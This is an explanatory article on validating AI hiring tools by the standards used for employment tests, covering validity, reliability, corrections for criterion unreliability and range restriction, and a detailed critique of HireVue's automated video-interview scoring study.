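# Validating AI systems that judge people by the standards used for employment tests

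## How employment tests are validated

Validating a test means checking whether its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Industrial and organizational psychologists, who study behaviour at work, have done this for more than a century with the tools employers use to choose people, such as written tests, interviews, work samples and personality questionnaires. Employers now also use AI systems to choose people. Some are models trained to score recorded interviews. Others are language models (general-purpose AI trained on text) that compare résumés, or agents that conduct interviews. Like a paper test, each produces a judgement about a person that somebody acts on.

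Suppose an AI system ranks candidate A above candidate B for a job in a call centre. If the employer hires only A, the ranking can't be checked, because nobody will see how B would have done. Even if the employer hires both and A does better, a coin toss would have had an even chance of picking A. Validating the system therefore requires evidence about many candidates. It also requires a definition of "better", which could mean learning the billing software faster, being more patient with angry callers, or being more likely to stay past the first winter. A system could be right about one of these and useless for the others.

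### Validity belongs to a use

American educators and psychologists set out their shared rules for tests in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations have published together since 1966. One of the three, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), says on its web page *Testing Standards* that the 2014 edition has been free to read since 2021. The companion document for hiring and promotion is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's US professional body. SIOP spent three years bringing the Principles into line with the 2014 Standards. Both documents are professional rules, while legal force comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. SIOP urges keeping those guidelines in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee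 Selection Procedures* (2025).

The Standards and the Principles both define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A claim that a test is valid must therefore specify the interpretation and the use. A typing test may support the conclusion that a new agent will log calls quickly but give no support to the conclusion that the agent will deal honestly with callers. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, point out that most formats, including video interviews and online games, can measure many traits and skills, so no format can be "universally valid".

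Some measurement theorists object that the definition runs together two separate questions, what a score means and whether an employer should act on it. Shepard (2016) argues that interpretation and use form one idea rather than a sequence of steps, because people design tests for a context of use and should study them for that purpose. For hiring tools, Shepard's argument seems more convincing. A recruiter wants a "call-centre fit" score in order to turn some applicants away, and a study that ignored this would leave out what most needs justification.

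Under this definition, a developer has to supply evidence for the uses it intends. An employer that buys a score built to find good sales staff and applies it to billing complaints has proposed a new use, so the employer has to supply the evidence for that use.

### Three kinds of evidence for one job

Validation normally starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of the job's tasks and the abilities they require. For agents who answer billing calls at an electricity company, a psychologist sits with them, reads call logs, and asks supervisors which tasks come up often and which do damage when an agent gets them wrong. Suppose the list is: find the account, work out why the bill rose, explain it in plain words, stay calm under abuse, and record the outcome.

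Content evidence shows that the assessment fairly samples what the job requires. For the billing job, the psychologist might write ten simulated calls and ask experienced agents whether the calls cover the listed tasks in sensible proportions and whether they include anything foreign to the work, such as legal vocabulary that no customer uses. That vocabulary would lower the scores of applicants with limited English for no good reason. Ten calls are easy to review this way, but many AI systems are not, because of the number of variables they use. Tippins explained in *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, a statement made for SIOP to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in early 2023, that AI-based assessments often draw on hundreds or even thousands of variables, which in many situations is too many for experts to judge against the job's requirements.

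Criterion-related evidence is evidence that scores relate to an outcome that matters, called the criterion. The criterion might be supervisors' ratings after six months, the share of customers who don't have to call again about the same bill, or whether the agent is still there after a year. In a predictive study, the company scores its applicants, hires some, waits, and then correlates the scores with the outcome. In a concurrent study, it tests its current agents and collects their ratings at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, but current agents may differ from applicants in how hard they try and how much they gain by faking. About 80% of the studies behind the field's summary figures are concurrent, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

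A bad criterion can make either design misleading. If a company measures success by short calls, for example, agents who get rid of difficult callers will do well, and a test that selects rude people may correlate strongly with the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) warned in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that gave construct validation its theory, that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. They imagined a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" serve as the standard for a new test. The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid and, when questioned, explains that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A supervisor's rating of a call-centre agent can rest on equally weak evidence.

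Some machine learning systems learn to tell a group of "good" employees from other people, then score applicants by how closely they resemble that group. Tippins calls such group labels quasi-criteria and holds that nobody should treat the scores as predictions of job performance without additional evidence. The "good" employees may share an accent, a university or a previous employer, and applicants may score well mostly because they share it too.

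Construct evidence is evidence that a score reflects the trait or skill it is named after and not something else. If the vendor of a video assessment reports a score for "patience", that score should correlate with other measures of patience, such as trained raters' marks for how each applicant handled a staged abusive call. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. The score should correlate much less with vocabulary, speed of speech or microphone quality, and these weaker correlations are discriminant evidence.

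Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this logic with an invented example. A test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. To claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, an investigator must rule out a rival explanation, that it measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat over exams. The investigator then finds that the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. Together these results make ambition look like a poor explanation, though no single one would have been enough.

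Construct evidence alone is not enough for an employer. Tippins observes that agreement between two measures of customer service shows that they are related but does not support a prediction about anyone's future performance. A correlation with performance is also not enough to show that a score is relevant to the job, because it leaves open how the score relates to the work. The job analysis is meant to establish that relationship.

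### From separate validities to one argument

Psychologists used to divide validity into separate types. In the early 1950s, an American Psychological Association committee that included Cronbach and Meehl distinguished four: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Writers soon combined the first two, which differ mainly in when researchers measure the outcome, leaving three. Each type suited a different reason for using a test. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care about something that the score on a block test predicts.

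When there are three types of validity, a test's maker can pick the easiest. Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, rejected the idea of "separate and substitutable" types. He combined them into one question about what a score means and what follows from acting on it. He applied this principle to any summary of a person's behaviour, including interview-like clinical appraisals, performance ratings and computerized verbal reports. A language model's paragraph on why candidate A suits a job better than candidate B is clearly such a summary.

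Messick named two threats to validity that every assessment faces to some degree. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment is too narrow. For example, simulated calls with only polite customers miss the part of the job that makes agents quit. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something the assessment isn't meant to measure affects the scores. A slow internet connection can make a timed video test harder for some applicants, while seeing the questions in advance can make a test easier. Both threats can affect the same score.

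Messick also wanted validation to include the social consequences of testing, which is the most disputed part of his theory. If one group gets fewer jobs because the test requires reading skill that the work does not, he counts the result as a fault in the measurement. If the difference comes from a valid description of the applicants, he treats it as a problem of social policy, which a society may still want to address.

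The unified view does not require every kind of evidence for every use of a test. A company with twelve agents cannot run a useful correlation study, and Messick allows it to rely more on other evidence if it can make a compelling case for using the test. Michael Kane, a later validity theorist, described how to make such a case. The test's user writes down the chain of claims that leads from a performance to a decision, then checks each one. For the billing agent, the claims might be that the scoring rules turn A's answers into the right number, that A would have scored about the same with other questions on another day, that people who handle simulated calls well also handle real ones well, and that hiring by the score gives better results than the company's other options. Strong evidence for one claim does not support the others, so a vendor with an impressive correlation may still have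 no evidence on whether the score would be about the same the following week.

### Reliability, and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated runs, raters, questions or occasions. Classical test theory treats a person's observed score as the sum of a true score, which is the average over endless repetitions of the procedure, and an error that changes with each repetition. Reliability is measured as the share of the variation in people's observed scores that comes from differences in their true scores. It ranges from 0, where all of that variation is error, to 1, where none of it is.

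Measured consistency depends on what is repeated. A fixed scoring program gives the same recording the same score every time. A vendor could report that as perfect consistency, but it would not show whether the applicant would get the same score in a second interview with different questions. A language model may even rate the same transcript differently on two runs, because many such systems generate text partly at random.

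If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a respectable reliability of .80, the typical error in one person's score is 10 × √(1 − .80), or about 4.5 points. The typical error in the difference between two people's scores is √2 times as large, or about 6.3 points. If A scored 63 and B scored 58, the 5-point difference is smaller than this typical error, and their order could easily reverse if they took the test again.

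Low reliability also limits validity, since noise cannot predict anything. When errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of criterion)

so the product under the root sets a ceiling. Performance ratings are noisier than most people expect. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of .61 for measures of overall performance in non-managerial jobs and .46 in managerial ones. Suppose a test with reliability .80 captured exactly the quality that supervisors of call-centre agents are trying to rate. Its correlation with their ratings would still come out at only √(.80 × .61), about .70.

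Asking more questions makes an interview score more reliable. If a single question has a reliability of .30, the standard formula for lengthening a test gives a reliability of .72 for six comparable questions. But a reliable score can still be consistently wrong. For example, height can be measured very reliably, yet it has no bearing on whether an applicant can explain an electricity bill.

### What a validity coefficient means

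The usual summary of criterion-related evidence is the validity coefficient, the correlation r between scores and the criterion. At 0 the scores are no help; at 1 they rank everyone perfectly. Values in between are hard to get a feel for, and it helps to turn them into chances. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution and vary jointly in the normal way, the chance that someone above the median score is also above the median in performance is

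0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see where this comes from, picture the applicants as a cloud of points, with scores running across and performance running up. At r = 0 the cloud is round and a quarter of the points lie in the upper right, where people are above the median on both. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the axes makes it round again, but the upper-right corner then opens from 90 degrees to 90 degrees plus arcsin(r), and its share of the people grows in proportion. Half of all applicants are above the median score, so doubling that share gives the formula.

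The chance is about 58% at r = .24 and about 64% at r = .42, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A 75% chance requires a coefficient of about .71.

The formula also applies to comparing A and B. For two applicants drawn at random, the difference between their scores and the difference between their performances also correlate at r, so the chance that the higher scorer is the better performer is again 58% or 64%. A system with a coefficient of .42, which is very good by the standards of the field, therefore puts two random applicants in the wrong order about 36% of the time. It does better when their scores are far apart and hardly better than chance when they are close.

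The system can still be useful to the company. Under the same assumptions, the average performance of the people it hires, in standard deviations above the applicant average, equals r times their average standardized test score. If the company hires the top tenth of a large pool, those hires average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their performance then averages about .74 standard deviations above the applicant average if r = .42, and about .42 if r = .24. Over hundreds of hires that is a considerable gain, and vendors naturally talk about it, but the tool still misjudges a great many individuals, and a rejected applicant has more reason to care about that error rate than about the average gain.

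### How well the established methods predict

A validity coefficient for an AI system needs a benchmark, and for more than twenty years the standard one was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which compiled the pooled results of studies on a wide range of selection methods. It reported high coefficients of .54 for work samples and .51 for both structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide.

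*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this work and concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The earlier estimates were too high mainly because they applied a large upward correction, suited to studies of applicants, to studies of current employees as well. The table compares the earlier and revised estimates, both of which are corrected figures. The "low end" is the value that a method exceeds in about nine out of ten settings, and the last column applies the arcsine formula to the revised estimate.

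| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, revised | Low end | Higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | 63% |
| Biographical questionnaire, weights fitted to outcomes | .35 | .38 | .26 | 62% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | 60% |
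| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | 56% |

Oh, Le and Roth disputed the lower estimates, arguing that the correction can also matter in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues replied that this would require a firm to have hired those employees using something very close to the new test and to have accepted a tenth of applicants or fewer, a combination they consider unlikely. They also report that practitioners were relieved by the revision because they had never been able to match the old figures in their own companies. That evidence is anecdotal, but it also supports the revised estimates, which look like the fairer standard.

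The methods at the top of the revised list are tied to particular jobs. Asking applicants to do the work, or to describe having done it, predicts performance better on average than measuring a general trait and reasoning from the trait to the job. Cognitive ability tests have fallen furthest. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century puts their validity at .23. The researchers suspect that, because jobs now involve less manufacturing and more teamwork, what supervisors count as good performance depends less on quick reasoning. Biographical questionnaires get their weights from fitting answers to later outcomes, which is roughly how a trained AI scoring model gets its weights. This approach worked before anyone called it AI, and it needed large validation samples then too.

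The average validity of structured interviews can mislead because validity varies widely between settings. In the middle 80% of settings, it ranges from .18 to .66, which means the chance that the higher scorer of two candidates performs better on the job ranges from 56% to 73%. Some of that variation reflects how carefully people built the interview, and some reflects different jobs and different ways of rating performance. A coefficient from a single employer, for an interview or an AI system, is therefore a weak basis for predicting how well the tool will work elsewhere.

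The right row for comparison depends on what the AI replaces. A system with a corrected coefficient of .24 would be better than an unstructured interview with a manager but worse than a well-run structured interview. Employers also combine methods, and the combinations that Sackett and colleagues examined still averaged .47 under the revised figures, down from .51. As of their writing in 2023, no comparable body of evidence existed for automated video interviews, game-based tests or software that scores text, although their readers had been asking for one.

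### The same standards for AI

SIOP's position is that AI gets no exemption. SIOP (2022) asked for "the same level of scrutiny" that employment tests have had for decades, and in January 2023 the society followed this with detailed recommendations on how to validate and use AI-based assessments. They rest on five principles:

1. Scores should accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome.
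2. Scores should be consistent, for example when the same person takes the assessment again, and should reflect characteristics that matter for the job.
3. Scores should be fair and unbiased.
4. Employers should use the assessment appropriately once it is in operation.
5. Developers should document every step and decision so that others can verify and audit them.

The 2022 statement had a slightly different five. In place of operational use it asked that content and scoring relate clearly to the job.

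Most items in both lists would be familiar to someone who validated paper tests in 1990, but AI makes several of them harder to satisfy. Machine-learning developers often report average prediction error instead of a correlation, so an employer cannot directly compare their figure with the benchmarks above. Some platforms can also update the algorithm whenever new data arrive. Tippins notes that each version therefore needs its own documented evidence, and that two applicants for the same job may have scores from different algorithms. Those scores might not be on the same scale.

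Psychologists use the word "fairness" for several things, and Tippins lists four. The first is equal outcomes for groups, which testing professionals reject as a definition of fairness, though they treat unequal outcomes as a reason to investigate. The others are equitable treatment, such as comparable testing conditions and a chance to retest; equal access, meaning that everyone can show the skill being tested without an irrelevant trait getting in the way; and freedom from bias. In public debate about hiring software, people often confuse adverse impact with differential prediction, but a tool can show either without the other. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the cause. Differential prediction means that the same score predicts different outcomes for members of different groups, which psychologists check by comparing the groups'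 regression lines.

Practice has fallen furthest behind on documentation. Tippins and colleagues found in 2021 that many, if not most, AI-based selection tests lacked adequate documentation, and that the evidence behind vendors' claims of better prediction or smaller group differences was often unavailable. According to NCME, the 2014 revision of the Standards already had to deal with the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them, including in automated essay scoring. An employer can still correlate a closed system's scores with the performance of its own agents, if it has enough agents and a decent criterion. But it is much harder to judge whether the content fits the job when the vendor will not disclose what the system scores.

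## A vendor's video-interview scores, tested against job performance

HireVue sells employers software that records and scores job interviews. An applicant sits alone in front of a camera, reads five or six set questions, and talks for a little under two minutes on each. An algorithm scores the answers to help the employer decide whom to consider further. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024) explain how the company builds these scores and compare them with job performance at five employers. They knew of no earlier study that had checked automated video-interview scores against employers' own measures of performance.

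The scores had an average correlation of .24 with job performance, before any correction. That number is hard to judge by itself because two standard corrections, one of them disputed, would raise it. Whether it is high enough also depends on which human interviewers the algorithm has to match.

HireVue's older assessments also analysed applicants' faces, but the company announced in January 2021 that it had stopped doing this. Liff and colleagues tested scores based only on the words people say. They left out facial expression because an earlier study had found larger group differences when models included nonverbal behaviour, and because some face-analysing models work less well on darker skin. They also left out tone of voice, so none of their evidence supports scoring faces or voices.

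### From an answer to a score

Psychologists at the company first drew fifteen competencies, such as composure, problem solving and service orientation, from the research literature, existing frameworks and job analyses for clients. For each one they wrote a definition, interview questions and a five-point rating scale with descriptions of behaviour. On the adaptability scale, for example, an applicant at the bottom worries about the extra effort a change will bring, and one at the top treats the change as a chance to learn.

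To get human ratings for training, HireVue then took between 1,386 and 2,829 recorded answers per competency from real applicants to many employers, and hired thirty people to rate them. Most had little experience of rating interviews, so before starting on each competency they practised on sample answers and discussed their ratings with trainers. At least two people rated every answer, and they also rated it for communication, which had no question of its own. The averaged ratings had a reliability of .66.

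Software transcribed the recordings and turned each transcript into thousands of numbers. Most of these record only whether a particular word occurs. Another 768 come from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that represents words in context, so "green" gets different numbers in "a green car" and "a green initiative". HireVue had first tuned RoBERTa to predict the communication ratings.

A regression model then learned how much weight to give each number. The adaptability model had 9,175 predictors and only 2,829 rated answers. With so few answers, ordinary regression could match the training ratings perfectly and still fail on new applicants. HireVue therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and added a second penalty for differences between demographic groups. Roughly, the model minimizes

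squared prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weights) + β × (group differences in scores)

A larger β gives smaller group differences but poorer agreement with the raters. Two psychologists looked at this trade-off and chose β for each competency. HireVue then applied the weights unchanged to new applicants and new employers.

HireVue fitted these weights to raters' opinions of answers, whereas weights for biographical questionnaires are fitted to outcomes at work. A model could reproduce the raters' opinions perfectly and still fail to predict job performance, which is why the five employer studies matter so much.

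### Agreement with the raters

Liff and colleagues tested how well the models agreed with the human ratings by training each model on nine tenths of the answers, predicting the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every answer had a prediction. Correlations between predicted and actual ratings ranged from .55 for team orientation to .74 for compassion, with an average of .66. Since the ratings have a reliability of .66, no score could be expected to correlate with them above √.66, or about .81. Dividing the average correlation by this limit gives an estimated correlation of about .81 between the models' predictions and the average rating of a very large panel of similar raters.

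It is less clear that the models had learned to measure fifteen different competencies. Scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average. The communication score correlated .74 with the other scores, compared with .66 with the raters' marks for communication. Liff and colleagues found that 13 of the 15 scores agreed significantly better with ratings of the same competency than with scores for other competencies. They call the overall evidence mixed and suspect that the shared interview method raises the correlations between scores. Tuning RoBERTa on communication ratings probably raises them further, since all fifteen models use the 768 numbers RoBERTa produces.

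An employer that buys separate scores for composure and dependability may therefore be getting two measurements of the same broader quality, such as how well a person tells a story about work. Human interviewers have the same problem. In one earlier study of live interviews, ratings of different traits agreed more closely than ratings of the same trait from two interviews.

Answer length is another possible influence. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, note that longer answers often get higher human ratings. They think this may be legitimate, because skilled applicants have more to describe. But they want developers to show how much of a model's prediction comes from length.

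To measure reliability over time, HireVue compared the scores of people who had taken the same competency assessment twice, because they reapplied for a job or applied for a different one. The average correlation between the two scores was .72. The typical error in one applicant's score is therefore √(1 − .72), or .53 standard deviations, and the typical error in the gap between two applicants is .75 standard deviations. For most competencies, the median interval between assessments was only one to two weeks, so the average correlation mainly reflects short-term consistency. Reliability ranged from .82 for communication, which averages over all the questions, to .51 for safety and compliance.

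### Differences between groups

Group differences in average scores are usually reported as Cohen's d, the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation. In the main sample the gaps for sex, age and ethnicity were small, ranging from −.14 to .06. A negative number means the group averaged lower than its reference group (men, people under 40 or White applicants). But the company had no self-reported demographics for this sample, so it used software to guess each person's group from a video still. In an earlier study, the software was 87% accurate for race and ethnicity. Wrong guesses tend to make real gaps look smaller because they mix the groups together.

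The research also found a larger gap than the −.14. Black applicants for the maintenance job described below averaged .20 standard deviations below White applicants. If scores follow a normal curve and the employer sets a cut-off that 25% of White applicants pass, about 19% of Black applicants would pass. Women scored slightly below men at the three call centres with data, by .09 to .14, while Black applicants scored slightly above White applicants at two of them.

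Liff and colleagues conclude that the models score people from different backgrounds fairly. The small gaps between groups are reassuring about adverse impact, but they don't test differential prediction, and none of the study's research questions covers it. This omission matters more because HireVue applies a penalty on group differences. Campion and Campion summarize a finding by Zhang and colleagues that an algorithm which statistically removes group differences must create predictive bias. HireVue's penalty only shrinks the differences, and the human ratings already differed very little between groups (an average d of −.02), so any bias from the penalty is probably small, but confirming that would require performance data for each group.

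### The five employers

For each employer, the researchers used a job analysis to choose which competencies to score. They then correlated the average score with a measure of performance that the employer supplied.

| Job | Competencies scored | Design | Criterion | People | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales, call centre | Drive for results | Predictive | Revenue relative to marketing spending | 228 | .27 |
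| Sporting goods retailer, call centre | Five, including composure and service orientation | Predictive | Quality score from supervisors, work standards and customers | 165 | .23 |
| Health insurance customer service, call centre | Five, including composure and problem solving | Concurrent | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | .26 |
| Maintenance work, manufacturer | Safety and compliance | Predictive | Supervisor rating after 90 days | 292 | .20 |
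| Insurance customer service, call centre | Composure and problem solving | Predictive | Supervisor rating after 90 days | 180 | .23 |

The five correlations average .24, weighted by sample size, over 1,124 people. Each is imprecise on its own. For the 165 agents at the sporting goods retailer, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .37. If the true correlation is the same in all five studies, pooling them narrows the interval to roughly .18 to .29, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance.

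Several features of these studies count in HireVue's favour. The people were not in the training data, the weights were fixed beforehand, and in four cases the interview came before the performance. A quirk of supervisors' ratings also can't explain the whole result, because the correlations were similar when performance was measured by customers or by sales figures.

The maintenance study has the weakest correlation and the most limited measurements. The interview score came from one question about safety and measured the competency with the lowest retest reliability. Supervisors gave a single rating on a three-point scale.

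### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Noise in the criterion lowers the observed correlation, and the usual correction reverses this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

With a reliability of .60, a common estimate for supervisors' ratings, this gives .24/√.60, or about .31. The formula does not correct for unreliability in the interview score, because an employer has to hire with the score it actually gets.

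A lower reliability produces a larger correction, so a vendor gains by assuming that the performance measure is unreliable. For a cautious estimate, Sackett and colleagues advise using the higher of two plausible reliabilities. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gives .68 for non-managerial jobs and recommends job-specific figures rather than an overall average. HireVue's result becomes .29 when corrected with a reliability of .68.

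Only two of the five studies used supervisors' ratings alone, so even a reliability of .68 may not fit the other three. For sales or productivity, the relevant reliability is consistency over time, which can be much higher. Sackett and colleagues cite supermarket cashiers whose speed in one week correlated .80 with their speed in another. The .31 is a reasonable estimate for comparing HireVue with other methods, but an exact figure would require the reliability of each employer's own performance measure.

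### Correcting for who got hired

The second correction is for range restriction. An employer that rejects low scorers never sees how they would have performed, and the people it hires have more similar scores than the applicants did. This narrower spread makes the correlation between scores and performance smaller.

In the simplest case, the employer hires on the score alone. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. The correction is

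r′ = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Selecting on the score changes how spread out the scores are, but not how much performance rises with each point or how far people scatter around that trend. If scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 among the people hired, performance rises by r per point and the scatter has a variance of 1 − r². Stretching the scores by a factor of U, while keeping the slope and scatter the same, and recalculating the correlation gives the formula.

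Sackett and colleagues recommend correcting for reliability first, so the calculation starts from .31. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and hires' scores one of 8, U is 1.25 and the corrected correlation is .38. With a U of 1.1, it would be only .34. Sackett and colleagues warn against working out U from the share of applicants hired, because employers almost never hire on one score alone. Assuming that the employer hired the top half of applicants strictly by score would give a U of about 1.66 and a correlation of .48, twice the observed one.

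Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object, as in their revision of the benchmarks, to applying a U taken from predictive studies to current employees, who were hired by some other route. Hiring on one measure narrows the spread of another only to the extent that the two are related. If an employer hired the top half of applicants on a measure that correlates .50 with the new test, the spread of the new test's scores would shrink by only about 8%. Sackett and colleagues say that different kinds of selection measure nearly always correlate below .50, and that the loss of validity becomes serious only from about .70. Correlations that high can occur when an employer replaces one vendor's test with a similar one. In other cases, they would leave the validity correlation uncorrected and tell the client that it is probably an underestimate.

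Critics reply that making no correction also assumes something, that U equals 1. Older reviews found similar observed validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which suggests to these critics that range restriction lowers validity about equally in both designs. On ability tests, the spread of scores among employees has averaged only about 70% of the spread among applicants. The critics would rather estimate applicants' spread from national norms, reduced by about a tenth, than accept a figure they expect to be too low. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they endorse the correction whenever the necessary information exists. They had objected to correcting in reviews of studies that don't report how the employees were hired.

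The dispute should matter less for HireVue than for old paper tests. Four of the five studies were predictive and used applicants' scores, so the objection about current employees applies only to the health insurance call centre. At the last call centre in the table, HireVue had scores for about 12,000 applicants and performance ratings for 180 employees, so it should be possible to calculate U directly. Liff and colleagues made no corrections because they knew little about how employers had combined the scores with other information. That rules out some versions of the correction, but Sackett and colleagues describe a newer one that needs only the ratio of standard deviations. Until someone reports that ratio, .31 is the figure to use, with the warning that the true value may be higher.

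### Which human interviewers?

A comparison is fair only if both figures have had the same corrections. Liff and colleagues compare their uncorrected .24 with an uncorrected average of .32 for structured interviews scored by people. After correction for criterion reliability, the algorithm's figure is about .31 and the benchmark is .42. With or without the correction, the algorithm provides about three quarters of the average gain in performance that a structured interview would. For two applicants picked at random, the higher scorer is the better performer about 60% of the time with the algorithm and 64% with the human interviewers.

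Even this comparison sets five studies, mostly of call centres, against 105 results from many jobs. It also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the interview format, because people may give less useful answers when they talk to a camera without follow-up questions, whoever scores them. In a better study, trained raters would score the same recordings without seeing the algorithm's scores, and researchers would then correlate both sets of scores with job performance. HireVue collected no human ratings at the five employers, which Liff and colleagues name as a limitation.

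Other researchers have come closer to that design. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six studies of machine-learning systems in real hiring programmes. One team used an algorithm to score written answers to assessment-centre exercises, which simulate a job's tasks, and another used one to score spoken answers in a job simulation. Both algorithms predicted performance about as well as human raters of the same material did. It is therefore plausible that HireVue's scores predict performance nearly as well as human ratings of the same recordings would, though the exercises and models were different.

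An employer with 25,000 applicants a year would need about 12,500 hours to have people rate a half-hour structured interview for each one. Few employers would pay for that, and many would instead use a quick phone call or a glance at a résumé. Liff and colleagues suggest their scores as a replacement for such early screening. This is sensible because .31 is well above the .19 benchmark for unstructured interviews, but they did not compare the scores with a recruiter's phone screen.

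Campion's (2025) review, *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, includes the HireVue study and concludes that machine learning predicts performance "as well as or better than existing hiring procedures". That is too strong for HireVue if the existing procedure is a good structured interview. Campion also compares machine learning's correlations with performance to those of mental ability tests, which he puts at about .20 uncorrected and .40 corrected. Correcting .20 for a criterion reliability of .60 gives only .26. Reaching .40 also requires a range-restriction ratio of about 1.6, and Sackett and colleagues dispute corrections that large. The uncorrected figures are the safer comparison, and on those HireVue's .24 compares well with the .20 for mental ability tests.

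### Raters, owners and other jobs

Training a model on human ratings has an advantage over training it to pick out people who resemble current staff, because the rating scale specifies what a good answer contains. Averaging over raters also removes some of their individual quirks, but not the errors they share. The raters were told to judge the content of the answers, but they watched the videos, so an applicant's looks or accent could have affected the ratings. None of the thirty raters was Black (47% were White, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic), while about 17% of the applicants in the main sample were. The ratings show no consistent markdown of Black applicants, so the lack of Black raters is more a weakness in the design than evidence of bias. Campion and Campion advise developers to focus on predicting job performance rather than only reproducing human ratings.

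Four of the HireVue study's five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University. The paper was peer reviewed at the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, and it reports unflattering results, such as the overlap between competencies. But the researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance or give a rule for choosing these five employers from the company's clients. If less successful studies went unreported, the average of .24 is too high. The company keeps the full set of questions, the transcripts and the videos private, though other researchers can request anonymized predictors and performance data. The wider literature has similar ties. Koenig and colleagues include staff of Amazon and of two assessment vendors, and Campion's review covers some of his own studies. An independent team with access to an employer's records could settle more than another vendor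 study of the same kind.

The five performance studies covered four call centres and one maintenance workforce, all in the United States. That is a narrow basis for Liff and colleagues' claim that the scores predict performance across a wide variety of jobs and industries. None of the studies involved a management job, although nearly a quarter of the applicants in the training sample were managers. The result transfers well to another call centre with a similar job analysis, but a hospital that wanted to use the scores for nurses would have to collect its own evidence.

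Vendors have to replace questions that leak, and a model trained on answers to the old questions may misjudge answers to the new ones. In one of the six studies in Koenig and colleagues, researchers used 7,017 answers to seven prompts about customer service, training models on some prompts and testing them on others. Campion and Campion report that the models transferred to new prompts, especially when the format and content were similar and when the training data included some answers to the new prompt.

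Applicants' answers may also have changed since HireVue's researchers presented part of this work in early 2022, before ChatGPT was available. An applicant alone with a camera can now read out an answer that a language model has just written, and Campion warns that unsupervised remote assessments may be open to this kind of cheating. Scores based only on words are particularly vulnerable to it. If many applicants did this, the correlation with job performance could fall while the retest correlation stayed high, because the same chatbot would help them both times.

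## Personality scores inferred from interviews and text

Some vendors sell personality scores as well as competency scores like HireVue's. A competency score for composure describes how well an applicant answered a question about, say, an abusive caller. A score labelled "conscientiousness" is a broader claim about the applicant, because conscientiousness means being careful, orderly and persistent in general, including during routine work that nobody is watching.

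Most studies use the Big Five, which are the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). Some use HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility. Psychologists usually measure these traits by questionnaire, but applicants can slant their answers, so employers would like to infer the traits from interviews instead. HireVue's competency scores overlap, which is a reason to doubt that scores with different labels measure different things.

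### Two traits, two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod table, a way to check whether scores measure the traits they are named for. An investigator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores with one another. The table shows convergent and discriminant evidence side by side.

Suppose observers watch some interviews and rate each applicant's conscientiousness and extraversion, and an AI system scores the same two traits. Each applicant then has four scores, which give six correlations. These are invented results for two systems:

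| Correlation between | A system that passes | A system that measures fluency |
|---|---|---|
| AI conscientiousness and observed conscientiousness | .50 | .45 |
| AI extraversion and observed extraversion | .60 | .55 |
| AI conscientiousness and observed extraversion | .15 | .45 |
| AI extraversion and observed conscientiousness | .05 | .45 |
| AI conscientiousness and AI extraversion | .25 | .85 |
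| Observed conscientiousness and observed extraversion | .20 | .20 |

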